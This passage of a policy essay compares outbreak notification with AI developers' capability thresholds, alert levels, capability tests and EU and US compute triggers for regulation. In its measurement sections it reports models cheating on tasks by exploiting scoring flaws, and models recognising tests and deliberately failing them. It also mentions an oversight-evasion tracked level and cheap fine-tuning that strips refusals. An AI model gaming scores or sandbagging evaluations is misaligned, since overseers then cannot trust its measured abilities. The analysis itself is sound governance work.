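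WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reported in August that Uganda had quickly controlled its outbreak and had no new cases after 16 July. In Congo the epidemic kept growing. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths there by 17 November, and identifies insecurity as the greatest obstacle to the response. Kenya and Nigeria had also had cases, but no recent ones. WHO kept the international emergency in place on 18 November and updated its recommendations on 27 November (WHO, 2026). It had not declared a pandemic emergency, which is consistent with the first condition, since nearly all the cases were in one country.

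The apparent fatality of the disease rose too. In May, suspected deaths were about a third of suspected cases, while by November 49% of confirmed patients had died. The two ratios use different counts, so they don't show that the virus became deadlier. In the last three weeks of the November data, 452 of 720 deaths occurred outside treatment centres. Teams that find many patients only after death are probably also missing survivors, which would make the later ratio too high.

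### Do losses deter governments from notifying?

Countries that report an outbreak can lose a lot of money. By common estimates, Peru lost about $770 million after reporting cholera in 1991, and India lost about $1.7 billion after a plague outbreak in 1994. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, nearly a quarter of WHO's member states imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended, according to the Stocking panel. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. South Africa complained that these governments were punishing it for being good at finding variants.

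Suppose, for illustration, that an early notice costs a government 300 million in lost trade and tourism, and that early help would save 2 billion at home and 10 billion abroad if the outbreak proved serious. Under the cost–loss rule, a government that considers only its own savings should notify only if the chance of a serious outbreak is above 15% (300 million / 2 billion). If it also counted the savings abroad, the threshold would be 2.5% (300 million / 12 billion).

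A government has more reason to notify early if the news is likely to get out anyway. If there is an 80% chance that someone else will reveal the outbreak, causing the same loss, notifying adds only 60 million to the expected loss, and the government's own threshold falls to 3%. WHO's right to use reports from newspapers, laboratories and other countries may therefore encourage early notices more than the legal duty to notify does. Confidentiality helps less, because the losses begin when the public finds out, and South Africa's scientists had announced Omicron openly.

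These losses give governments a motive to stay silent, but they aren't evidence of how often governments do so, since a successfully hidden outbreak would not appear in the records. Some long delays have other causes. Guinea took three months to identify Ebola because doctors had not expected the virus there and had few means to test for it. Better laboratories would have helped Guinea more than any promise about trade.

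The WHO messages of June 2014 and the committee's advice in June 2019 are more direct evidence that fear of economic harm delays emergency declarations. In May 2026 WHO advised governments not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, because such measures push people towards unmonitored crossings. But the advice is not binding, so a government considering whether to notify WHO can't count on others to follow it.

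## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

Like a government facing a new outbreak, a company developing advanced AI usually sees the evidence of danger first, and acting on it costs the company money. Since 2023, leading developers have published frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out what they will do if a model becomes able to help cause severe harm. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed the idea, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy.

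### From a capability to a safeguard

A developer first identifies ways a model could contribute to a disaster, such as helping an attacker shut down a power grid. The ability a model would need to do this becomes a capability threshold. The developer then designs tests to show how close each model is to the threshold, and decides which safeguards to require for models that reach it. Deployment safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and closing abusive accounts. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy without the deployment safeguards.

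Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company's staff studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. They divided each attack into phases, from reconnaissance to the final damage. One or two experts per attack estimated what each phase had cost, and the staff estimated how much of each phase AI could automate.

Suppose a cyberattack has three phases. Reconnaissance costs 30, writing the malicious software costs 50, and getting through the target's defences unnoticed costs 20. A model that does 90% of the work in the first two phases reduces the total from 100 to 28, making the attack about 3.6 times cheaper. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's threshold for help with cyberattacks was a tenfold reduction. Even if the model did all the work in the first two phases, the last would still cost 20, so the model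 could not reach the threshold without helping with that phase too. A high score on individual hacking exercises is therefore only indirect evidence that a model has crossed the threshold.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover four areas:

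- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour
- AI research, where automation could make AI harder to control.

Version 3.1 also introduced lower "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level to serve as an internal notification threshold. Staff run "early warning evaluations" and compare the results, along with expert opinion, with the alert threshold. According to the company's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the threshold is intended to guarantee that if a model is below it, no model developed before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level.

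The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level depends on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them. In the first version of its framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing power, and after every three months of further training. If a measured ability doubles every four months and tests are three months apart, it can grow 1.7-fold between tests, so the alert threshold should be no higher than about 60% of the critical level. If the ability doubles every two months, the threshold should be no higher than about 35%. This safety margin has to cover growth between tests as well as error in the estimate, whereas the margin for magnitude readings only had to cover error.

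Google DeepMind has published these findings on models at or near an alert threshold:

| Published | Model | Danger | Alert threshold | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyberattacks | Reached | Not reached |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Cyberattacks | Reached | Not reached |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Weapons | Reached | Undecided, later "not met" |
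| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Cyberattacks | Reached | Not reached |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyberattacks | Reached | Not reached |

After the first cyber alert, the company added safeguards and tested more often. For the weapons alert, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to reach the alert threshold, but staff needed more study to decide whether it had reached the critical level. The company released the model anyway, with extra safeguards and an internal safety case, a written argument that the safeguards made the risk acceptable. By November it had concluded that Deep Think was below the critical level.

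The cyber tests also became less informative as models improved. Deep Think solved 4 of 12 hard challenges in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 in November, which left little room to measure further improvement. Google DeepMind had by then added 13 harder challenges, but Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. That result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 20%, so the new set could not yet show how quickly the model was approaching the threshold.

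Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September 2026, came closer to such thresholds. Zvi's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google DeepMind's finding that it cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is "approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The same applies to a tracked level for evading human oversight. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of it. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the company first released Argon to vetted cyber defenders and was giving the US government early access under a voluntary scheme.

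Crossing an alert threshold does not oblige Google DeepMind to tell anyone outside the company. Under version 3.1 of its safety framework, it "aims" to inform governments if a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A model does not meet that condition if the company considers its safeguards adequate. By contrast, governments receive asteroid notices when the chance of impact reaches 1%, long before anyone has to act. Privately notifying a government when a model reaches an alert threshold would have few drawbacks, and officials could prepare while the company was still deciding what the results meant.

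### OpenAI's cyber classifications

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. It is "Critical" if it could open up new routes, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. High models must have safeguards before release, and Critical models must also have them during development.

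| Date in 2026 | Classification | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High | More automated monitoring, and advanced functions only for vetted users |
| 7 August | GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical | A pause in internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls |
| 1 September | GPT-6 Astra: Critical | Full cyber abilities only for a small group of testers |

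OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the February classification as a precaution, made without definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from end to end. Reuters reported the August classification in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), and OpenAI described the September one in *Path to Astra* (2026). Only the August and September classifications are successive estimates for the same model. During the 25 days between them, OpenAI could tighten its controls before it knew that the higher level applied. If it had waited for a firm finding, internal work on the most dangerous version would have continued under weaker rules.

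OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and two days later began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Unlike a volcano observatory, which can't postpone an eruption, a developer can choose when to release a model, so it can wait for better evidence without exposing the public. However, employees may be using the model in the meantime, and each week of delay costs revenue and may help a competitor.

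The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI went ahead with the release, so it must have judged that it had met this requirement. In August, Axios had reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that changes were coming, after a July incident involving the company's AI agents. On 1 September OpenAI still used the existing Critical label for Astra, so the promised rewrite had not yet replaced the framework's levels.

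### Anthropic's precaution and its later rewrite

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, to its model Claude Opus 4. These included better protection against theft of the model's weights and filters to stop it from helping with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. In one of Anthropic's trials, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% on average with the model's help and 25% with only the internet.

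Anthropic's policy at that time committed it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Collman, Rogero and Brewer's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* pointed out that the company had already dropped an earlier promise to plan its finances around such a pause. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pause commitment too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

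A serious argument for this change is that if the most careful developer stops while others continue, it loses its influence and the risk to the public may barely fall. But every developer can reason the same way, so a threshold with this exception may never stop anyone in a close race. The rewritten policy relies more on published plans and risk reports, which let outsiders see a danger but don't commit the company to stopping.

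Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reports that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that Anthropic judged it had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In 2025, being unable to rule out a lower threshold had been enough to trigger new safeguards. Because CB-2 is a higher level, a model can be known to help dangerous people and still fall below it. A reader who knows only that a model is "below the threshold" could easily underestimate what it can do.

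### How unstable the measurements are

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's staff time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to a model. They fit a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours means the model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

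In June 2026, METR estimated this horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3, 71, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The lowest estimate counts these runs as failures and the highest counts them as successes. Neither method is clearly right, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have managed the task honestly if it had found no shortcut.

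METR had also warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its estimates are unreliable above 16 hours. It has few tasks that long, so when a model succeeds at most of them, the task length at which its success rate would fall to half lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Such assumptions matter even for shorter horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a correction that lowered estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

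Some of these errors matter much more than others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time for horizons of about four months. At that rate, a 20% correction moves the date at which a model reaches a given level by about six weeks, while the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours moves it by a year and a half.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices tried laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus, some with access to AI models and others with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core series of tasks. Pooling the results for the individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

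That interval ranges from a modest hindrance to a substantial increase. If a developer sets its threshold at a doubling of success, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that the true effect is at least that large. With the same central estimate, the researchers would have needed slightly more than twice as many participants to reduce that chance to 5%. With the original number of participants, the chance that the true effect reaches a threshold of three times is about 1%.

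The best evidence about real-world harm tends to arrive after the decision it should inform. The laboratory trial ran in the summer of 2025, but its final results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models. When assessing Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used preliminary results from a similar trial, which had tested an earlier Gemini model. Written planning tests are faster but may produce different results. Anthropic's 2025 planning trial found a 2.5-fold gain, well above the laboratory trial's central estimate, although the participants, models and tasks all differed.

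### Why test results tend to be too low

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model through better instructions, more computing time, extra tools or further training. If testers do this badly, the model looks weaker than it is. If a model succeeds at an attack in 10% of attempts, a test with one attempt per task gives a 10% success rate, but an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. An attacker may also spend months on a single target, while testers have to cover many dangers before a release date.

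Google DeepMind acknowledges that others may put much more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than it puts into assessing them, and sees this as a reason to test conservatively. It makes an exception for AI research because it doubts that anyone will try much harder than its own engineers. In that area, it also uses records of how much AI has sped up the company's own work.

Test scores are also biased downward when a model recognises tests and deliberately fails them. If a model could solve 60% of a set of dangerous tasks but deliberately fails half of those because it recognises them as tests, it will score 30%. Repeating the test will not reveal the problem, because every run has the same bias. Zvi reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models, but finds mixed evidence on how much this affected the results.

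Collman and colleagues conclude that tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, and criticise developers for treating the results as an upper bound. They are right about ability in general, but a threshold based on harm also depends on things the tests don't measure, such as whether a person who gets accurate instructions has the materials, equipment and practical skill to follow them. Google DeepMind calls model tests highly uncertain proxies for actual harm. A score can understate a model's ability and still overstate the danger, so developers need separate evidence of what the model can do and of how likely that is to lead to harm.

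### A halt at a two-month horizon

One proposal is to halt development when a model reaches a METR time horizon of two months, or 334 hours at about 167 working hours a month. The next table shows how far GPT-5.6 Sol was from this threshold under each estimate, assuming horizons double every four months.

| Estimated horizon | Doublings left | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 4.9 | 20 months |
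| 71 hours | 2.2 | 9 months |
| 270 hours | 0.3 | 5 weeks |

The last estimate is "more than 270 hours", so the model might already have been over the threshold. A government applying the rule would have had plenty of time or none, depending on a scoring decision little known outside METR.

A safety margin would not fix the rule. If cheating counted as failure, the two scoring methods' results for Sol would still differ by a factor of about 24. To be sure of stopping any model that might reach 334 hours under the most generous scoring, the government would therefore have to stop development at a measured horizon of 14 hours. METR had already put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026, so the rule would have required an immediate halt rather than setting a distant limit.

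The proposal has the advantages that an independent organisation measures the horizon, the same figure applies to every developer, and no company can reword it. But the horizon is a proxy, since a model could become dangerous in biology without being able to complete two months of software work. The threshold is also about 20 times longer than the tasks METR can measure reliably. METR would need much longer tasks and a fixed rule for handling cheating, and a second group should be able to reproduce its figures. Until then, a long horizon is a good reason to alert governments and run more tests, but is not enough by itself to justify ordering a halt.

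### The case for "cannot rule out"

Many developers treat a threshold as crossed unless their tests rule it out. Google DeepMind states that if it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model as having reached it and applies safeguards. This approach is appropriate when most testing errors make a model look weaker than it is, because waiting for proof of danger would miss models whose abilities the tests had failed to reveal.

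The standard also gives developers a reason to improve their tests, since a company with better evidence can avoid unnecessary safeguards. Precautions can be temporary. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had extra safeguards while Google DeepMind studied it further, and the later finding that it was below the critical level did no harm to the public. Astra, by contrast, received a provisional warning and then a firm classification at the higher level.

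Taken literally, however, the standard applies to almost any model, because no test can reduce a probability to zero. Developers must have some higher probability in mind as a cutoff, but they don't publish it. By the cost–loss rule, safeguards that cost a twentieth of the loss they prevent are worth applying at a 5% chance that the threshold has been crossed. A halt that costs half as much as the loss it prevents would need a 50% chance. A 13% chance, like the one calculated for the biology trial, would justify the safeguards but not the halt. If a developer says only that it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the chance is 1% or 40%.

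The standard also applies earlier when measurements are worse. If estimates could be too low by a factor of *k*, and the measured ability doubles every *T* months, the label will apply about

*T* × log<sub>2</sub> *k*

months before the best estimate reaches the threshold. With a doubling time of four months, an uncertainty of a factor of four gives eight months. A factor of 24, as with Sol's horizon, gives more than 18 months. During that time, almost every new leading model would carry the label, and it would no longer distinguish a model that has just come within the margin from one that is far more dangerous.

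Google DeepMind's cyber alerts already show part of this effect. Every model in its published sequence from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold, though their abilities differed considerably. The alert still helped keep safeguards in place, but after the first model it could no longer indicate a change.

Once the safeguards are in place, developers also have less reason to find out whether they were necessary. Study is expensive, and a finding that the model had crossed the threshold could bring stricter obligations. Developers could avoid this by setting a date for a follow-up decision and publishing a rough probability with the label. After enough cases, outsiders could check whether the probabilities were calibrated, which they can't do with the few unquantified cases so far.

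False alarms also do harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), an industry association report, describes the difficulty of setting cyber thresholds and choosing safeguards. Many abilities that help attackers also help people find and repair flaws. If a model refuses to discuss software weaknesses, defenders lose a tool, so early access for vetted defenders is often a better precaution than a general ban. For biological weapons, where few legitimate users need the most dangerous help and defence is slow, the same level of doubt justifies tighter limits.

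### Who decides, and when the threshold changes

Developers mostly judge their own models. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a staff group advises on classifications and safeguards, senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer made the decision. Google DeepMind's internal safety council decided whether to release Deep Think, but version 3.1 of its framework refers only to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of that version, welcomes the tracked levels but finds the new governance section thin and external accountability limited.

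Outside testers can provide evidence but have no veto. Google DeepMind had independent groups test an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, which it considered similar enough to the final one. The groups chose their own methods, and their results agreed with the company's. That agreement is reassuring, although the company decided what the combined evidence meant.

Developers can also rewrite a threshold as their models approach it. The next table compares version 3.1 with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 2.0.

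| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Significant help to an actor with few resources, with a substantial increase in ability to cause mass casualties | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattacks | High-impact attacks become at least ten times cheaper | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
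| AI research | Progress much faster than in 2020–24, for example twice as fast | Progress much faster than historical rates |
| If available safeguards are not enough | The response may include holding back release or further development | The corresponding passage no longer mentions a hold |

The company had adopted the new wording for weapons and cyberattacks by November 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that September's changes would identify the threats that need the strictest measures. Expected harm is closer to what people care about than the price of an attack, because a tenfold cost reduction might matter little if the attack remained too difficult for most criminals. But outsiders would find it much harder to check an unpublished estimate of expected harm than to argue over whether a model made attacks ten times cheaper.

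Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google DeepMind's weapons alert threshold in August 2025. In November, Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold under the revised framework, even though it did significantly better on one set of biology tests. The alert status changed partly because the method did, as can happen when a health ministry changes its case definition. Google DeepMind kept its precautionary safeguards for weapons in place, so the change did not immediately reduce public protection.

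Some of the changes make the rules stricter. Version 3.1 recommends stronger security for models at the critical levels for weapons and cyberattacks, and the tracked levels extend the framework to lesser dangers. A ban on revisions would lock in definitions that researchers wrote before they understood the danger. It would be better for developers to report the first few models after a revision under both the old and new definitions. A developer could also apply any looser threshold only to models whose training began after the change, so that it couldn't loosen the threshold for a model it already wanted to release.

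Some rules let the required safeguards depend on what competitors have released. When Google DeepMind judges the remaining risk from a model, it may consider whether similarly capable models with weaker protection are already public, since one more such model would then add less danger. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, and the total risk can become severe even though no single release adds much.

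### What experts agree on, and common tiers

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts, out of 379 invited, on 98 statements in autumn 2024. They generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify when a model has crossed one. They also wanted different kinds of threshold for different purposes, such as closer scrutiny or stopping development. Most thought a company should publicly disclose a breach and inform key stakeholders, but they disagreed on what else it should do.

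This supports separating notification from action, and goes further than Google DeepMind's current commitment to governments. But only about 115 people answered the later questions, including those on reporting. The survey predates all the cases described here, so the experts weren't judging how alerts had worked in practice. It also did not ask directly whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and Schuett and colleagues warn that the questions may have implied they are.

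The experts disagreed about how many levels there should be. Several proposals would group models into common risk tiers, so that each tier would mean roughly the same thing at every company. OpenAI's "High", Google DeepMind's "critical" and Anthropic's "CB-2" now refer to different abilities and lead to different safeguards. A minister who hears that one company's model is High and another's is below critical can't tell which is more dangerous.

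The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires developers that sign it to define measurable risk tiers, based at least partly on what models can do, and to include at least one tier that their model hasn't reached. This last requirement prevents a company from running out of thresholds as its models improve. But each company still defines its own tiers, so they may not match across companies. The Frontier Model Forum reports an emerging consensus among its member companies on core cyber thresholds, which could provide a common definition. Governments should be wary, however, of leaving that definition to the companies alone.

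Common tiers would also spread mistakes. If all developers use the same weak test, they may all miss the same danger, and they will have reason to train models that score just below the threshold. Shared definitions with separate tests would reduce this problem. For example, two companies could agree that a tier begins when a model's help makes a novice twice as likely to complete a specified laboratory task, then measure this independently and test each other's models. If their results differed by as much as METR's three estimates for Sol, governments would know to give the tier little weight.

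## Training compute as a trigger for notifying regulators

Tests of what an AI model can do come late and can produce widely different results, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol did. Training compute, the total computation used to train a model, is much easier to establish. It is measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States use training compute to decide which developers are subject to a regulator's oversight.

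### The European rule

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The notice gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and describes how the developer estimated it.

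The developer must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The same threshold therefore triggers both notification and action. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. These can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

A developer can argue in its notice that its model is an exception. It has to supply the evidence, such as forecasts of poor benchmark scores, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exception, because a model with good safeguards still poses risks that someone has to manage. If the Commission agrees with the developer, the duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

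The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria it lists include capability tests, the number of users and access to tools. Developers can ask for a review of such a designation after six months. The guidelines describe no similar review for a model that crossed the compute threshold and later fell far behind the leaders, so this alert has no clear stand-down level.

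Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the law after amendments that took effect in July 2026. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the duties on general-purpose models already apply. The 10<sup>25</sup> threshold appears to have still been in place in late November.

### Estimating the compute

For a large language model that uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on every piece of text, the Commission gives an approximation:

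compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and adjusting the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

An estimate of 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations is 4% below the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, but the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 6.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If errors follow a bell curve and 30% is two standard deviations, there is about a 39% chance that the model is over the threshold. A developer that wanted to be sure of notifying in time would have to notify once its estimate reached 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

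Later training can also push the model over the threshold. The Commission counts all compute from the start of the main training run, including compute used for updates the same developer makes after release. In this example, further training that used just over 4% of the original run's compute would be enough.

The formula can give very inaccurate estimates for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, from December 2024, had 671 billion parameters, used 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of the threshold, if it counts only the parameters used for each token, and 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, six times the threshold, if it counts all of them.

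Developers must also decide which compute to count. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training text and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out compute used for safety tests and failed experiments.

A company that modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it doesn't know the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act news rules on general purpose AI start applying* (2025). This spares small firms that adapt models for ordinary uses. But someone can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of that compute, so the rule misses some of the modifications that matter most.

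### A figure known before training

A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed used. With 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second, and 40% utilisation, a run reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 29 days. A developer that reserves that many chips for two months knows beforehand that the model will cross the threshold.

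The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main run begins, and to notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold. Regulators can therefore learn of a model months before anyone could test it. The estimate may change if the developer extends the run or stops it early, but the developer controls both. The estimate doesn't depend on how skilfully testers question the model, and the model can't lower it by failing tests on purpose. An error of 30% is also small compared with the 24-fold spread in METR's estimates for Sol.

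The weakness of a compute trigger is that regulators mostly have to rely on the developer's own figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three organisations, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers, urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use. The Commission can demand information, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that it sent its first formal requests, which concerned safety, security and training data, on 29 August 2026.

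### California and New York

The first American compute threshold was almost entirely a notification rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about models they had trained, or planned to train, with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act kept the figure of 10<sup>26</sup> and added a revenue test for the heavier duties.

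| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Annual revenue | No test | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| What follows | Notice within two weeks, testing and safeguards | A published safety framework | A published safety framework and registration with the state |
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

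California counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its rule covers developers who have started training and intend to pass that threshold, but it does not require a separate notice when they pass it. The New York legislature originally used a $100 million threshold for compute spending to identify large developers, but later amendments replaced this with California's revenue test.

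The revenue test protects universities and small companies from heavy paperwork. However, it measures past sales, and a laboratory can raise billions before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence was reportedly worth $32 billion in 2025 without a product. Such a company would be exempt from California's heavier duties even if it trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Spending on compute would have been a better test of which developers can build the most powerful models.

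### Better methods and the same threshold

Training compute is a proxy for danger only as long as a given amount of it produces roughly the same ability. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train can be matched three years later with 10<sup>25</sup> / 27, or about 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

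The rate at which algorithms become more efficient is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | Needed after three years to match 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
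|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

The last figure is below 10<sup>23</sup>, the level at which the Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. But an average rate may not apply to small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the measured gains between 2012 and 2023 depended on training at large scale, and that small models had improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If so, dangerous abilities will reach small models later than the table suggests.

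A compute threshold can miss capable models. DeepSeek-V3's developer reported performance comparable to that of leading closed models, with about a third of the training compute that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk. The Commission could still designate such a model, but only after learning about its abilities in some other way.

More compute does not always mean a better model, even within one company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a less capable model released six months earlier. It argued that OpenAI had got more from extra training after the main run than from making the main run larger. OpenAI did not publish the compute figures, and Epoch expected later models to need more compute again.

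### Compute spent at use

Modern models can also improve their answers by using more compute on each question. None of this counts as training. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations for each token it processes. After 24 trillion tokens, this processing will have used as much compute as training did, but the total that counts toward the legal threshold will not have changed.

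Two customers using the same model can get very different results if one requests a short answer and the other runs hundreds of attempts and keeps the one that works. A threshold on training compute assigns the model the same risk in both cases. Adding up everyone's use would not fix this, since a million harmless conversations can use more compute than one serious attack. Capability tests at several levels of inference compute would be more informative, though they come later.

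Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, leaves another gap. The Commission does not count the large model's training compute toward the small model's total. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a model with 500 billion parameters, has it generate a trillion tokens of private text, and trains a model with 30 billion parameters on that text and 9 trillion other tokens. Generating the text takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and training the small model takes 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Together these come to 28% of the threshold, although some of the small model's ability comes from a model trained with five times the threshold. If the developer never sells the large model in Europe, the Commission may not hear of either model.

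### How many models cross the threshold

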